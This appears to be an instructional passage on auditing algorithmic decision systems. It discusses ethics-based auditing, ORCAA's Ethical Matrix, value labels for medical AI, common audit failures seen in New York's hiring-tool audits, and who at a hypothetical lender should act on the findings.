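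New York's audits report ratios. Researchers and audit firms have proposed fuller kinds of report, which suit different readers.

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define *ethics-based auditing* as a structured process for assessing whether the behaviour of a person, organisation or system is consistent with relevant principles. They combine three kinds of audit. For our lender, a *functionality audit* would examine the reasoning behind the 15% cut-off, a *code audit* would find the \$10,000 penalty in the training program, and an *impact audit* would measure the approval gap. Mökander and Axente (2021) describe the process as voluntary but formal, and say it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law.

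This approach is close to the one in the lender's record. Its weakness is that an organisation may write its own principles, and so can pick ones that justify what it already does, which Mökander and colleagues call "ethics shopping". A lender that promised only to "price risk accurately" might pass easily. The auditor can reduce this problem by reporting undeclared values as well as broken promises.

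There is little evidence yet on how well these audits work. For his doctoral thesis, Mökander (2023) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent one with an outside auditor. He discloses that AstraZeneca also funded his research. He warns that, without agreed standards, claiming that a system has been audited may create "a false sense of security".

Cathy O'Neil's audit firm, ORCAA, starts from the people affected. Its *Ethical Matrix*, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes, has a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each of their concerns. The auditors ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or help them, then colour the cells. Red means that the system could gravely harm the group or breaks a hard constraint, yellow means that it raises some ethical worry, and green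 means no worry. Our lender's matrix might look like this:

| | Refusal of a good borrower | Default | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | Yellow | Red | Green |
| Applicants in group B | Yellow | Red | Red |
| The lender | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

People without technical training can read this and argue with it, and it can reveal concerns that the lender's policy left out. But red marks two different kinds of problem, and the difference matters for ethical frameworks. Default is red because it could ruin a borrower, though other benefits might outweigh that harm. The gap is red because the lender promised never to accept one, whatever the benefits. An auditor could mark broken constraints, such as the gap, with a separate symbol.

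ORCAA also asks which factors may legitimately explain a difference between groups. The lender might say that its gap disappears once the auditor compares applicants with the same credit score. That answers the complaint only if the score is a fair basis for comparison. Paying a mortgage has long helped people's credit scores, but paying rent has helped only recently and only in some versions, which favours groups with more homeowners. When Colorado drafted testing rules for life insurers, its insurance regulator decided which factors insurers could control for, including age and tobacco use, so insurers could not choose them after seeing their results.

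In 2026, Goldberg and colleagues proposed a label for medical programs, *Values In the Model*, in the journal *NEJM AI*. Their example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A program shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but neither program would show them whose interests had influenced it.

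To write the label, testers would run each program on a large library of cases in which values conflict, and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. A label could show that a program's choices usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients, or that it leans towards aggressive treatment. Developers would also state whether they had deliberately trained the program towards a viewpoint. Goldberg and colleagues also want to refresh the cases periodically, because developers are likely to train new models on any widely used set.

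A busy doctor could read such a label in seconds, much faster than an audit report. But doctors should be cautious with it, because in the choice experiments on medical dilemmas, a model's order of priorities often changed when different physicians tagged the cases, and some priorities changed within months when a new version came out. A label should therefore carry a version number, a margin of error and the instructions that the hospital gave the model. It should also show how often the model changed its choice when a patient stated a wish, because its average leaning is a poor guide to how it will treat a patient with unusual wishes.

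### How audits go wrong

An auditor can follow all these steps and still produce a reassuring report about a bad system. These are the usual causes:

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What counters it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer chooses the measure that suits it | No document from before the tests mentions the measure | Fix the claims in advance and report every measure tested |
| The deployer pays and can replace the auditor | The auditor has never published a failure | Let a regulator or another outside body choose the auditor, and disclose the fees |
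| The auditor lacks access | The report relies on invented data or on other firms' data | List what the auditor asked for and did not get |
| The deployer updates the model | The report has no version number, or an old one | Repeat the main tests at each update and keep the old reports |

New York's audits contain examples of each. Some employers reported results at several cut-offs without making clear which one applied to their own applicants. One firm reported that tools had "passed" various standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything. This could mean that the firm audited only good tools, or that clients with bad results didn't publish them, so it is a reason to examine the auditor more closely but doesn't prove dishonesty.

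Access was worse than the published ratios suggest. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and one audit generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually make a tool look fair to every group, because they don't come from the tool. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. Since employers set different cut-offs, one could be rejecting women at a far higher rate than the pooled figures show.

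Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that employers or auditors were posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a new model or different applicants. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive run by the enforcing agency.

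Somebody has to pay the auditor, so deployers can't avoid that problem altogether. Mökander and Axente emphasize independence from the ordinary chain of command. On that view, an internal team that reports directly to the board may be more independent than an outside firm that hopes to sell the same client another audit next year. For systems that keep learning, they also want continuous monitoring, because these systems could change unchecked for months between yearly audits.

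The record should also include any refusal of access. If our lender had refused to rerun its training, the auditor could have reported the 5-point gap but not the trade-off between fairness and profit behind it. The auditor should then enter "too little evidence" for the promise never to trade fairness for profit, and give the refusal as the reason. Otherwise a deployer could improve its results by withholding evidence.

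### Who has to act

Mökander and colleagues say that an audit can provide useful information but not guidance on how to act on it. The auditor should therefore assign each gap, with a deadline, to someone who has the authority to close it.

For an unmet priority, that person is whoever controls the part of the system that caused the broken promise. At our lender, the head of credit risk can change the cut-off, and the data science team can replace the \$10,000 price with a limit on the gap. A lender that bought its model may control the cut-off but not the target variable, so its contract should oblige the vendor to help. The directors could instead withdraw the promise, but they should do so publicly, and the record should still show that the lender broke it while it was in force.

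Data scientists should not resolve a conflict between priorities, although they often do so by default when they pick a model. The lender's directors promised both to serve borrowers' interests and to ensure equal approval, so they have to decide which comes first when no model can achieve both. Where two laws conflict, the decision belongs to legislators or courts, and the deployer should tell its regulator about the conflict.

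Someone at the lender needs to be responsible for the extra interest charged for past lateness, and able to either defend it in public or remove it. Borrowers should have a chance to comment first, since they may know why people miss payments. The manager who holds the records of hardship arrangements has to follow up with the other eight borrowers and keep better records from now on. If the true success rate is near 80%, the lender would need about 250 arrangements to measure it to within 5 percentage points, so a small lender may have to accept a less precise estimate.

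Once the lender raises its cut-off from 15% to 17.8%, it should also consider searching its logs for rejected applicants whose predicted risk fell between the two, and inviting them to apply again.
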